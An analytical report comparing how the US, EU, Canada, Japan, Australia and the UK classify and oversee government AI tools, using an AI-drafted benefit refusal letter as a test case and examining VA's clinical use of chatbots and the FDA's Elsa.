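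That conclusion is probably right. The inspectors' findings rested on evidence they had gone back to, and the report makes recommendations to an official rather than decisions about individual patients. But OMB's phrase is "a principal basis", which is easier to meet, so an office that asks only whether AI was *the* principal basis will leave out uses that belong in the class.

The inspectors' check was also better at catching hallucinations than omissions. Comparing Copilot's statements with a transcript shows whether the transcript supports them, but it can miss a worrying remark that Copilot left out. Inspectors who had conducted the interviews had a fair chance of remembering such a remark. Even so, they checked the output, which the memo doesn't clearly require even for high-impact uses. Other offices could do the same however their tools are classified.

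### How often agencies take a presumed use out

OMB's 2025 inventory labels these determinations "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact". AI Analytics, which built its register from OMB's own data file, counts 110 uses with that label and 445 high-impact uses. Agencies therefore determined that about one in five of the 555 uses in the two groups were not high-impact.

Some departments determined far more often than others that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. Among active uses at DHS in January 2026, 51 were high-impact and 46 had been presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the figures were two and 13, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* If those counts carried over unchanged into OMB's file,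 the two departments made more than half of the 110 determinations.

One of the DHS determinations is for ELITE, a generative tool from the software company Palantir that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. According to FedScoop, DHS's reason was that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. But officers may use an address to decide which door to knock on, and if the tool picked up an old one from a warrant, they could arrive at a stranger's home. The determination could still be right if officers confirm every address in another record first, but DHS doesn't mention such a check in the reason FedScoop reports.

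HHS has a somewhat better case for a Palantir tool that handles information about families separated at the border. Border officials have to send HHS certain details about a separated child's parent, which arrive as free text, sometimes with required items missing. The tool, which HHS describes as agentic AI, extracts the details so that staff can search them and follow up on gaps. HHS classed it as safety-impacting in 2024, but now says it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices", according to FedScoop. Finding a gap and asking for the missing information is fairly safe, but a misread name is more dangerous because the field looks complete and nobody has a reason to follow up.

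HHS gave nearly the same reason for AI that extracts data from "notices of concern", which are reports about the safety of children released from its care. A similar tool in the 2024 inventory also recommended which notices staff should handle first, but the new entry doesn't mention that function. If HHS removed it, staff rely on the AI less than before, which is a legitimate reason to reconsider the classification. But HHS receives hundreds of these notices a day and has a backlog. If staff sort them by the extracted fields, an urgent case could still be left until last because the AI missed a sentence about abuse.

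The figure of 110 also leaves out uses that an agency never acknowledged as presumed high-impact. HHS plans to have generative AI read essays from applicants for health service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS placed this use in one of the top classes in 2024 and now lists it as simply not high-impact. That classification is harder to defend than those of the two extraction tools, because a low first score could determine whether a person ever reads the essay.

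Critics disagree about whether the problem is HHS's reading of "principal basis" or the phrase itself. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology questioned whether HHS's reading was faithful or "opportunistic", and complained that its justifications were only two sentences long. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the phrase sets "a pretty high definitional bar", which suggests that agencies could apply it honestly and still leave out uses with serious consequences. Both may be right, and a two-sentence justification is rarely enough to tell which explanation fits a particular tool.

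Just Security blames the standard itself as well as DHS. DHS (2024) reviewed all its AI uses that year and classified 39 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Just Security argues that in many other cases the department seems to have decided a tool was not rights-impacting because a person reviewed its output. One such tool translates and extracts information from emails and phones, and that information may end up in an investigation or prosecution. Just Security wants to treat every AI use in immigration as rights-impacting. Human review would then no longer keep a tool out of that class, but the class would also include a tool that schedules meetings at an asylum office, and the agency would have less time to test the tools that summarize evidence.

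Better explanations would help more. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination and its justification. But OMB's reporting instructions for 2025 include a procedure for publishing waivers and none for publishing determinations, and the inventory has no field for the justification. FedScoop reported that in July 2026 Customs and Border Protection removed a traveler identity app from the class without giving a reason, and deleted the risk management answers it had already filled in.

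Agencies also decide in different ways. The Department of Energy has a working group with a checklist and the Department of Transportation has an expert committee, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). Whatever the process, a useful justification would add perhaps two sentences stating what else the decision rests on and who compares the AI output with it.

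### The EU's exception for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar way out. The Act lists high-risk uses, including tools that help authorities examine asylum applications. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception covers systems intended to do one of the following:

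- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment.

The Act's introductory recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. HHS describes its extraction tools as doing almost exactly this. Preparatory tasks include searching files and translating initial documents, so EU lawmakers were willing to exempt some of the uses that are hardest to check. Polishing the language of a letter that a person has written could also qualify as improving completed work, but drafting the letter from scratch would not.

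"Materially influencing" is closer to the 2024 American wording, "significantly influence", than to "a principal basis". How much difference this makes depends on a disputed reading of the article. On one reading, performing one of the four tasks is enough for an exemption, so a search tool is exempt because searching is preparatory. On the other, the developer must also show that the tool does not materially influence outcomes, and a search tool that often determines which evidence an officer sees could fail that test.

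The developer makes the initial assessment and must document it before putting the system on the market. In the US, the agency that uses the tool decides. A developer can intend a summarizer for preparatory work and never learn that an overworked office reads only the summaries. The American test is better in principle here because it depends on how the output is actually used in the decision.

The EU exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health, economic situation, reliability or behavior. An AI summary that rated an asylum seeker's credibility would almost certainly count as profiling, even if an officer read the whole file and made the decision. A neutral summary of the same file probably would not, although the choice of which facts to include can affect the applicant just as much.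 M-25-21 has no equivalent limit, so a US agency can remove even a tool that scores individuals from the high-impact class if it decides that the score is not a principal basis for what happens to them.

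## Graded levels and high-risk lists in other countries

A US agency that decides a use is not high-impact doesn't have to apply any of the seven minimum practices to it. Other governments take different approaches. Canada sorts systems into four levels, and the EU lists high-risk uses in law. Japan and Australia have officials assess the risk of each use, while the United Kingdom relies on general principles and has no risk classes.

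All of these can be applied to the AI-drafted letter that refuses a benefit and may give the wrong appeal deadline. In this version, an officer refuses a disability claim, a generative tool drafts the letter from the case file, and the officer signs it.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central office that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the directive and last amended it in June 2025. Departments had until June 24, 2026, to make their older systems comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that builds digital services for governments. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decisions.

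The directive covers generative AI and tools that only assist an official. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a system that summarizes client information for officers who determine eligibility. That system is in scope however heavily the officers rely on the summary, whereas a US agency could keep it out of the high-impact class by arguing that the summary isn't a principal basis for the decision. Canada also includes pilots if their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but OMB lets US agencies run limited pilots without the minimum practices.

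Summarizing a news article is out of scope, and so is drafting documents when this doesn't affect anyone's rights or interests. A tool that drafts refusal letters is close to that boundary but should be in scope, because a letter with the wrong appeal deadline affects the claimant's interests. A department could still argue that the tool only wrote up a decision the officer had already made. If the tool also picks the reasons for refusal out of the file, it is almost certainly in scope.

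For a system in scope, the department completes an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of design and again before launch, and publishes the final result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
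| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to reduce the risks, such as consulting people and protecting privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. For example, one system at Public Services and Procurement Canada had a raw score of 54, which the deduction reduced to 46, and this put it at level II.

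The letter tool would probably reach level II or III. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists disability benefits as an example of social assistance, one of the decision types a department can select. The department would also have to report that the tool uses personal information and free text such as medical notes, and that a refusal could affect someone's income for years. None of the risk questions is about how often the system's text is wrong. The closest one is about how badly the system could affect people it wrongly includes or overlooks.

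The level determines how much review the system gets. The peer review requirements below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other requirements follow the wording the Secretariat proposed in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), before the 2025 amendments.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
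|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | People do quality assurance and can override the system | Same as level I | A person makes the final decision and reviews the system's decisions or recommendations | Same as level III |
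| Explanation | A general one on a public website | Also an individual one with every refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Button's account differs on one point, since it has the deputy minister approving level II systems as well.

The largest step is between levels II and III. A system can decide by itself up to level II, but from level III a person has to make the final decision and review what the system decided or recommended "for accuracy and appropriateness". This requirement is more specific than OMB's "suitable" oversight, and for a tool that recommends refusing a claim it would amount to an output check. It fits the letter less well, because a letter is neither a decision nor a recommendation, so an officer could satisfy the wording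 by making the decision personally and still sign a letter with the wrong deadline.

A peer reviewer examines the impact assessment and other project documents, and confirms the level before going any further. But under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, reviewers assess the documentation "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so an expert could approve the letter tool without comparing any letters with their files. The department's own testing is more likely to show how often the letters are wrong. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required tests for unintended bias and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. The 2024 proposal added the word "accuracy", without a sample size or a maximum error rate.

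The explanation may help a claimant more than any of this. From level II up, a person refused a benefit should learn the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. A claimant who reads that the tool relied on a 2019 medical report can object that there is a newer one. In the US, agencies no longer have to tell people that AI contributed to an adverse decision. The explanation is a weaker safeguard in the letter example because the same tool could write it, and a hallucinated reason would then appear in the document meant to expose it.

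Veterans Affairs Canada has a real tool similar to the example. Its Claim Summary Tool turns the medical and service records in a disability claim into a structured summary with links to the original documents, according to the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026). The links let employees quickly check a statement that looks odd, but they are less useful for catching omissions, because no link leads to a record that the summary left out. The department says its employees always review the information and make the final decision, but that could mean they read all the records or only the summary.

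Some uses of generative AI are not assessed with the questionnaire because they involve no decision about a client. For these, Canada has a separate Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence and a shorter list of do's and don'ts in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*. The guide makes employees responsible for the accuracy of the content they use, whatever the stakes. If a department decided that its letter tool was only a drafting aid, the guide would be the officer's main instruction to check the letter. But it is only guidance, and it does not require peer review or a published assessment.

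### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act is a law, so it binds companies as well as governments, and regulators can fine those who break it. It bans a few practices outright and lists uses that count as high-risk. The list includes these public-sector uses:

- evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
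- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including how reliable the evidence is
- assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, or the risk that someone will offend
- helping judges to research and interpret facts and law
- deciding who gets into a school or university, and grading students
- recruiting, promoting and dismissing staff
- sorting emergency calls by urgency.

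Under Article 6(3), a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task.

The tool's developer, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the duties. It must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must state that level and how the developer measured it. This is an advantage over M-25-21 because a benefits office would at least receive an accuracy figure, although a figure that counted spelling and facts together could hide many wrong deadlines. The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it, including by interpreting, disregarding or overriding an output, or stopping the system. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the risk that OMB left out of its 2025 training requirement.

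The agency that uses the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. These duties make it possible to check the letter, but they don't require anyone to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns that simply adding a human to the process doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

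The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration and asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate. EU lawmakers chose not to write a similar rule for text, perhaps partly because a face match is a single claim that two people can confirm or reject, while a letter may contain about twenty claims.

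Public bodies must also assess a listed system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. They describe how and how often they will use the system, who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how to complain. They then notify the national regulator. A conscientious office would notice at this stage that someone could lose their benefit because a letter gave the wrong appeal deadline, but the assessment doesn't require the office to measure how many letters contain that error.

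None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the new date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A benefits office that installs a letter tool in 2026 could therefore use it for more than three years before the Act's high-risk rules applied to it, although data protection law and the claimant's ordinary rights of appeal apply in the meantime.

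Whether the high-risk requirements would apply at all depends on what the tool does. If it reads the file and works out grounds for refusal, it is helping to evaluate eligibility and belongs on the high-risk list. If the officer types in the decision and the reasons, and the tool only turns them into a polite letter, the developer has a good argument that it is not high-risk. That argument is sensible for the reasons, which the officer supplied, but it doesn't cover the appeal deadline, which the tool may add itself.

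### Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom

Japan's scheme is unusual in dealing specifically with generative AI. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's IT policy, issued a guideline in May 2025 on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, and staff who plan a new use complete a check sheet to see whether it might be high-risk. The sheet covers who will use the tool, the nature of the work, whether it involves confidential or personal information, and whether an official judges the output before the government uses it. If a use may be high-risk, the ministry reports it to an expert advisory board and can get advice.

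In Japan, human judgment of the output therefore counts toward a lower risk. Under OMB's M-25-21, by contrast, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Japan's approach gives ministries a reason to build in a review, which is good if the review happens. But a ministry using the letter tool could truthfully record that an officer signs every letter even if nobody reads them.

Australia issued its policy in August 2024 and revised it in December 2025, adding an impact assessment for uses that could cause more than minor harm or materially influence administrative decisions. Officials rate each risk as low, medium or high based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and complete a fuller assessment if any is above low. The fuller assessment covers how the agency has tested the tool and will monitor it, and whether the agency is ready to intervene. A tool that can put the wrong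 deadline in a refusal letter should get at least one rating above low, because a disabled person who misses an appeal can lose years of income.

Australian agencies must also publish a statement about their use of AI. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, looked for statements from 173 government bodies in November 2025 and found 101. The median statement had 498 words and required roughly college-level reading. All of them mentioned compliance with regulations, and more than 92% described some form of monitoring. These statements predate the impact assessment, so they don't show how well it works. They do suggest that a disclosure requirement without specific questions about errors produces statements of about 500 words on all of an agency's AI use, which leaves little room to report details such as how often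 one tool gets a deadline wrong.

The UK government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, has ten principles for officials, including meaningful human control at the right stages. It doesn't sort uses into classes, so each department works out what control the letter tool needs. Central departments must also publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record has space to describe how staff review the tool's outputs and how well the model performs, which makes it more informative than OMB's inventory form. Whether the letter tool needs a record depends, as in Canada and the EU, on whether writing up a decision counts as influencing it.

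*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the most practical British advice on review. It recommends that organizations log what reviewers do, including when and why they challenge or override the system, and test the review process on a sample of decisions. If a benefits office's log showed that officers had signed 5,000 drafts and changed none, either the tool was remarkably good or the officers weren't reading the drafts. The office could find out which by comparing a hundred of the letters with the case files.

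### The refusal letter in all six schemes

The classes below are for a tool that writes the letter from the case file after the officer has decided.

| | Class of the letter tool | Main checks of the tool | Required check of each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High-impact, because sending the letter is an action with legal effect | Testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, monitoring | Only if the agency considers it "suitable" oversight |
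| Canada | Probably level II or III | Testing, peer review, monitoring | None at level II; at level III, a review of decisions and recommendations that may not extend to the letter |
| European Union | High-risk if it works out the grounds for refusal, and probably not if it only words them | From December 2027 at the earliest: stated accuracy, a rights assessment, monitoring | None, but an officer must be able to override the draft |
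| Japan | Depends on the check sheet, where the officer's review counts toward a lower risk | Possible advice from an expert board | None specific to refusal letters |
| Australia | At least one risk probably medium or high | An impact assessment that covers testing and monitoring | None |
| United Kingdom | No classes | A public record, if the tool significantly influences decisions | None, only the principle of meaningful human control |

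None of the six clearly requires the officer to compare the letter with the file before signing it. Canada comes closest at levels III and IV. Other governments may expect officers to check outputs, or make checking easier, but it would be hard to identify a rule that an office broke by skipping the check.

The timing of the rules explains this. Canada wrote its directive in 2019 and the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, when the typical government system returned a score or a recommendation. The main risk with a score is that an official follows it too readily, so the rules make sure that a person really decides. The officer in the example did decide, but the danger comes afterwards, in a document that the rules treat as a record of the decision.

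Everyone accepts that refusing a disability benefit is serious, but the six schemes also differ on how to classify a tool that drafts the refusal. The tool's class depends on whether drafting counts as part of the decision, and under almost any of the schemes a department that wants fewer obligations can reasonably argue that it doesn't.

### Four levels or two classes

People dispute whether AI in hiring is high-impact partly because the United States has only two classes. A tool that summarizes résumés probably deserves an accuracy test and an outside review, but perhaps not everything that a tool for diagnosing cancer needs. Canada, which has more levels, can put it at level II. With smaller steps between levels, a department also gains less by arguing that its tool belongs one level lower.

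But Canada's scored questionnaire has several weaknesses of its own. Each department assesses its own system, and when it doesn't know an answer, the instructions are to "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. On questions about risk, however, a department that hasn't looked into a danger can get a lower risk score than one that has looked and found it.

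The 15% deduction can also move a system down a level. Suppose a benefits system has 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the system's score falls to about 81, or 48%, which puts it at level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Some of those 62 points may come from consulting the right offices and limiting who can see the data, which are worthwhile but don't make the system's decisions more accurate. Any raw score from about 51% to 58% can drop a level this way.

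A less obvious problem is that the points are added together. A system with the maximum score on every question about impact and on the type of decision, but zero on everything else, would have 60 points. That is 36% of the maximum, or level II. Adding every available point for data would bring it to 115 points, or 68%, which is still only level III. No real system would score so unevenly, but the arithmetic shows that severe consequences for people are not enough to put a system in the top half of the scale. In the US and the EU, one serious effect or one listed use can be enough to qualify.

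The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has studied Canada's assessment, warns more broadly that scores from such tools can create new risks through errors and misinterpretation, especially when users have little guidance. A score such as 48% is mostly a sum of officials' judgments about their own project, although it looks like a measurement.

Canada has some protection against departments scoring their systems too low. Peer reviewers have to confirm the level and stop if the answers don't match the evidence, so Button isn't quite right that nobody independently verifies the levels. But systems at Level I, the lowest level, get no peer review, so a department that scores a system low enough also avoids the expert who might have noticed. Publishing the answers helps, since a claimant's lawyer or a journalist can read and dispute them.

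The US system's two classes leave no score to manipulate, but agencies can still argue about "principal basis", sometimes in just two sentences. Canada's system seems better, more because of its 65 published answers than its number of levels. The answers give outsiders far more to examine, even if some are generous. The system would be better still if anything that could have a very high impact on someone's rights, health or income had to start at level III or above, whatever its other scores and however good its mitigation.

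More levels would also be more useful if higher levels required closer checks of the text. For the refusal letter, this could mean testing the tool on more old cases and comparing more of each letter with the file. In Canada, moving the tool from level II to level III mostly means requiring better-trained staff, more senior approval, and a human decision, which the officer in this example has already made.

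## Classifying the tool or the use

Most frameworks classify uses of AI, but agencies buy and approve tools. When a tool has one purpose, such as drafting refusal letters, the agency knows what it is classifying. But agencies also give staff general-purpose chat tools, which can draft a refusal letter, a birthday message or a psychiatric assessment. If an agency describes such a tool by its most ordinary use, it may never classify the serious uses separately.

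This happened at VA, where the inspector general began a review in October 2025, issued a warning in January 2026 and published the full findings in June.

### Two ways to draft the same note

VA's Ambient AI Scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. VA classes it as high-impact, so the seven minimum practices apply. The pilot began at 10 medical centers in October 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz, and GovCIO's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise* reports that about 4,000 staff use the tool.

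Staff may also use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in a transcript or rough notes, ask for a visit note and copy the result into the patient's record. VA classified neither tool as high-impact. According to MeriTalk, VA described VA GPT in its 2025 inventory as helping with administrative tasks.

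VA OIG found evidence of clinical use in an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of the app's 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarizing patients' care and 6 for other purposes. VA also classes clinical summaries as high-impact, so the 73 prompts for notes and summaries were for work much like what it treats as high-impact when done with other tools.

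Employees chose which prompts to share, so the clinical proportion of all use could be much higher or lower than 59%. One prompt might have produced a thousand notes or none, and VA has no way to measure clinical use. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the tools, but Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) points out that the inspectors gave no such figure. That number seems to be the sum of the 10,997 and 4,835 people active on two internal discussion sites over 90 days, and some people probably used both. Far more people have access to the tools, and VA's *Building the Future* (2025) reports more than 100,000 VA GPT users in all kinds of jobs.

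VA's AI offices encouraged clinical use, so they had good reason to expect it. They gave regular presentations on generative AI in health care, hosted the prompt-sharing app and drafted instructions for using VA GPT in clinical documentation. Yet one AI leader told the inspectors that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

### The search engine comparison

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. A hospital doesn't test Google before a doctor looks up a drug interaction, and it holds the doctor responsible for using the answer sensibly. The leaders likewise emphasized users' responsibility. They put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

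OMB had encouraged this attitude in M-25-21 by telling agencies to cut unnecessary bureaucracy. In an email that VA (2025) released, the department's AI chief welcomed the policy for streamlining VA's obligations and emphasizing results over studies and analysis. After the January warning, a VA official said clinicians use AI only for support and staff always make care decisions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026).

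The inspectors called the search engine analogy flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool transforms its sources into new content, such as a visit note drafted from a transcript. The analogy is reasonable for a general medical question, although neither chat tool could search the web during the review, so the answers could be out of date. (VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.) It is much weaker for a note, which goes into the patient's record. The next doctor will read the note as an account of the visit and may have no transcript to compare it with.

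Users' responsibility is a better argument, but it applies equally to the Scribe. Doctors sign their notes and were usually in the room, so they have a good chance of spotting an invented symptom whichever tool wrote it. VA still decided the Scribe needed testing and monitoring.

Some errors also form patterns that no single user can see. Suppose a tool swaps two similar drug names in one note out of 2,000. A doctor who drafts 20 notes a week would see the error about once every two years and probably dismiss it as a fluke. A thousand such doctors would together see it about ten times a week, but nobody would notice the pattern unless someone collected their corrections. The inspectors wanted the chat tools to have this kind of feedback loop.

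If anything, the chat tools need more testing than the Scribe, because their users write their own prompts. The inspectors cite a clinical study as evidence that prompts strongly affect errors.

It is less clear that every AI-drafted note meets the definition of high-impact. A note, like a refusal letter, records a decision already made, but other clinicians may base later treatment on it. VA has already classed one note-drafting tool as high-impact. According to Air Force Times, VA also classes its public chatbot on VA.gov as high-impact, so it does not exempt all chatbots.

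VA could have recorded clinical drafting with the chat tools as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact" and published its reasons. Nextgov/FCW reports that VA used that label for none of its 367 inventory entries.

### No documented injuries

The inspectors documented missing safeguards but did not identify any patient injured by an AI-drafted note. They searched for mentions of AI in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 staff reports of errors and near misses a year, and found none.

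Finding no AI-related incidents in the reporting system is only weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI. If a chatbot put the wrong dose in a note and a nurse gave it to the patient, the patient safety manager might file a medication error without recording, or even knowing, that AI was involved. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet."

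VA also couldn't identify AI-drafted records afterwards. If it learned that VA GPT had been confusing two drugs for six months, it would have no list of notes to correct.

Part of the problem was organizational. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the January memorandum, describes an informal collaboration between the chief AI officer and the acting director of the three-person National AI Institute. Neither team had coordinated with the patient safety center when introducing the chat tools for clinical use. The center had asked in 2025 to add AI to the reporting system's list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision.

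### The recommendations and VA's response

The inspectors made three recommendations to the under secretary for health:

1. Review current use of the chat tools, define the permitted clinical uses and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the Scribe should be adapted for the chat tools.
3. Add AI risks to existing patient safety monitoring, and train staff to recognize and report AI-related events.

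John Bartrum, then under secretary, agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. VA promised guidance requiring performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training, along with technical controls and penalties for inappropriate use. These are most of the minimum practices, and VA could adopt them without classifying the tools as high-impact.

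The target date for all three is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact uses to comply or stop. VA's plan mentions no limits on clinical use in the meantime, so staff can keep drafting notes with untested prompts.

Soon after the January warning, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the center supplied safety information for upcoming tools. It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. But in early July 2026 VA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open. Other people will have to finish the work. Bartrum left in July, according to Kime (2026), in *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*, and VA's chief technology and AI officer had already announced a departure in March.

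### Five remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a list of permitted uses. For example, VA could allow staff to summarize published guidelines with a chat tool but forbid them to draft suicide-risk assessments. VA would have to keep the list current and monitor use to know whether staff followed it. A rule about data is easier to apply. According to R&D World, HHS gives all its staff ChatGPT for administrative work but bars them from entering protected health information. A nurse can usually tell more easily whether a page is about an identifiable patient than whether a task counts as "clinical". But the rule also forbids harmless tasks, such as simplifying the wording of a patient's appointment letter.

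A stricter remedy is to classify the tool by its most serious foreseeable use. VA GPT would then have become high-impact as soon as VA expected doctors to draft notes with it, whatever its inventory entry said about administrative tasks. But the minimum practices would also cover people who use it to write meeting agendas. An extra hour of training for 100,000 users would take about 50 working years in total, though this might not be a serious obstacle because users told VA that they save two to three hours a week. Testing is harder because an open-ended tool has no complete list of tasks to test. GAO's *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025) reports that VA has also had difficulty complying with federal AI policy and finding enough technical resources. VA could therefore end up testing everything superficially.

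It would be better to list the serious uses separately. "Drafting visit notes with VA GPT" would be a high-impact use case with its own tests, while "drafting emails with VA GPT" would not. This also fits OMB's definition better. The agency would need to make some effort to find out what its staff do with the tool, but VA could have started with the 79 clinical prompts on its own site.

An agency can also block some uses technically. The software could detect patient identifiers, refuse certain requests or direct the doctor to the Scribe. This works even when staff forget the rules, but filters make mistakes. One might wrongly block a question about hospital supplies, or wrongly accept a clinical note because the doctor had removed the patient's name. Some blocked users would probably turn to a chatbot on their own phones, where the agency has no control over patient data.

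Supplying tested prompts would preserve more of the tool's usefulness. The inspectors suggested that VA refine prompts and test them for error rates. If VA chose five prompts for notes, and clinicians spent ten minutes comparing each of 100 outputs per prompt with its source, the testing would take about 83 hours. Testing all 73 prompts for notes and summaries the same way would take more than 1,200 hours. VA would have to repeat at least some of the work whenever the model changed, and the results would mean less if a doctor edited the prompt or pasted in half a transcript.

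Moving high-stakes work to purpose-built tools is the most expensive remedy, but it lets the agency control the instructions and test one task thoroughly. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*, reports on VA's $775.7 million contract for ambient scribes. VA put the cost of the VA GPT pilot at $1.25 per user per month, which would be $1.5 million a year for 100,000 users. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the contract may run for several years and buys much more than safeguards, but they show why an agency might prefer the chat tool. VA's strategy is to buy general-use tools by default when they meet its needs.

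Purpose-built tools also take time to reach everyone. VA plans to expand the Scribe gradually (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*), so some clinicians will have only the chat tools for a while. The military moved faster, with a six-week limited release of a similar tool in late 2025 and a phased rollout to military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026 (Defense Health Agency, 2026, *Ambient listening to support warfighters*). Even once it is available, a tool that records visits doesn't help a doctor summarize a 300-page chart.

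VA's best interim choice is probably to list clinical drafting as a high-impact use of the chat tools and supply a few tested prompts for it. Neither step needs a new contract or should have to wait until April 2027.

### Elsa at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, has combined several of these remedies in Elsa, the generative AI tool it introduced in June 2025. The FDA had Elsa built for its own staff, but it is nearly as general-purpose as VA GPT. The agency's privacy assessment (FDA, 2025) describes a chatbot that helps staff draft, research, summarize and analyze, and allows them to enter any type of information for their work. R&D World, however, presents Elsa as specialized AI for high-stakes work, in contrast to the department's ChatGPT. Making a chatbot private and secure protects companies' confidential data but does not limit what employees can ask it to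 do.

The planned uses of the FDA's AI tool included drafting communications, summarizing reports of harm from drugs, and identifying priorities for inspection, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* considered the work on drug harms potentially high-risk.

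The FDA at first relied mainly on users to verify Elsa's answers. On-screen notices asked them to do so and told them that Elsa was not a "decision maker", according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS also reported a technical control described by Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, who said that Elsa had to give citations when working on documents and therefore "can't hallucinate". But a model can cite a real page and still misstate its contents. Athni mentions reports that the first version of Elsa invented studies and misrepresented research.

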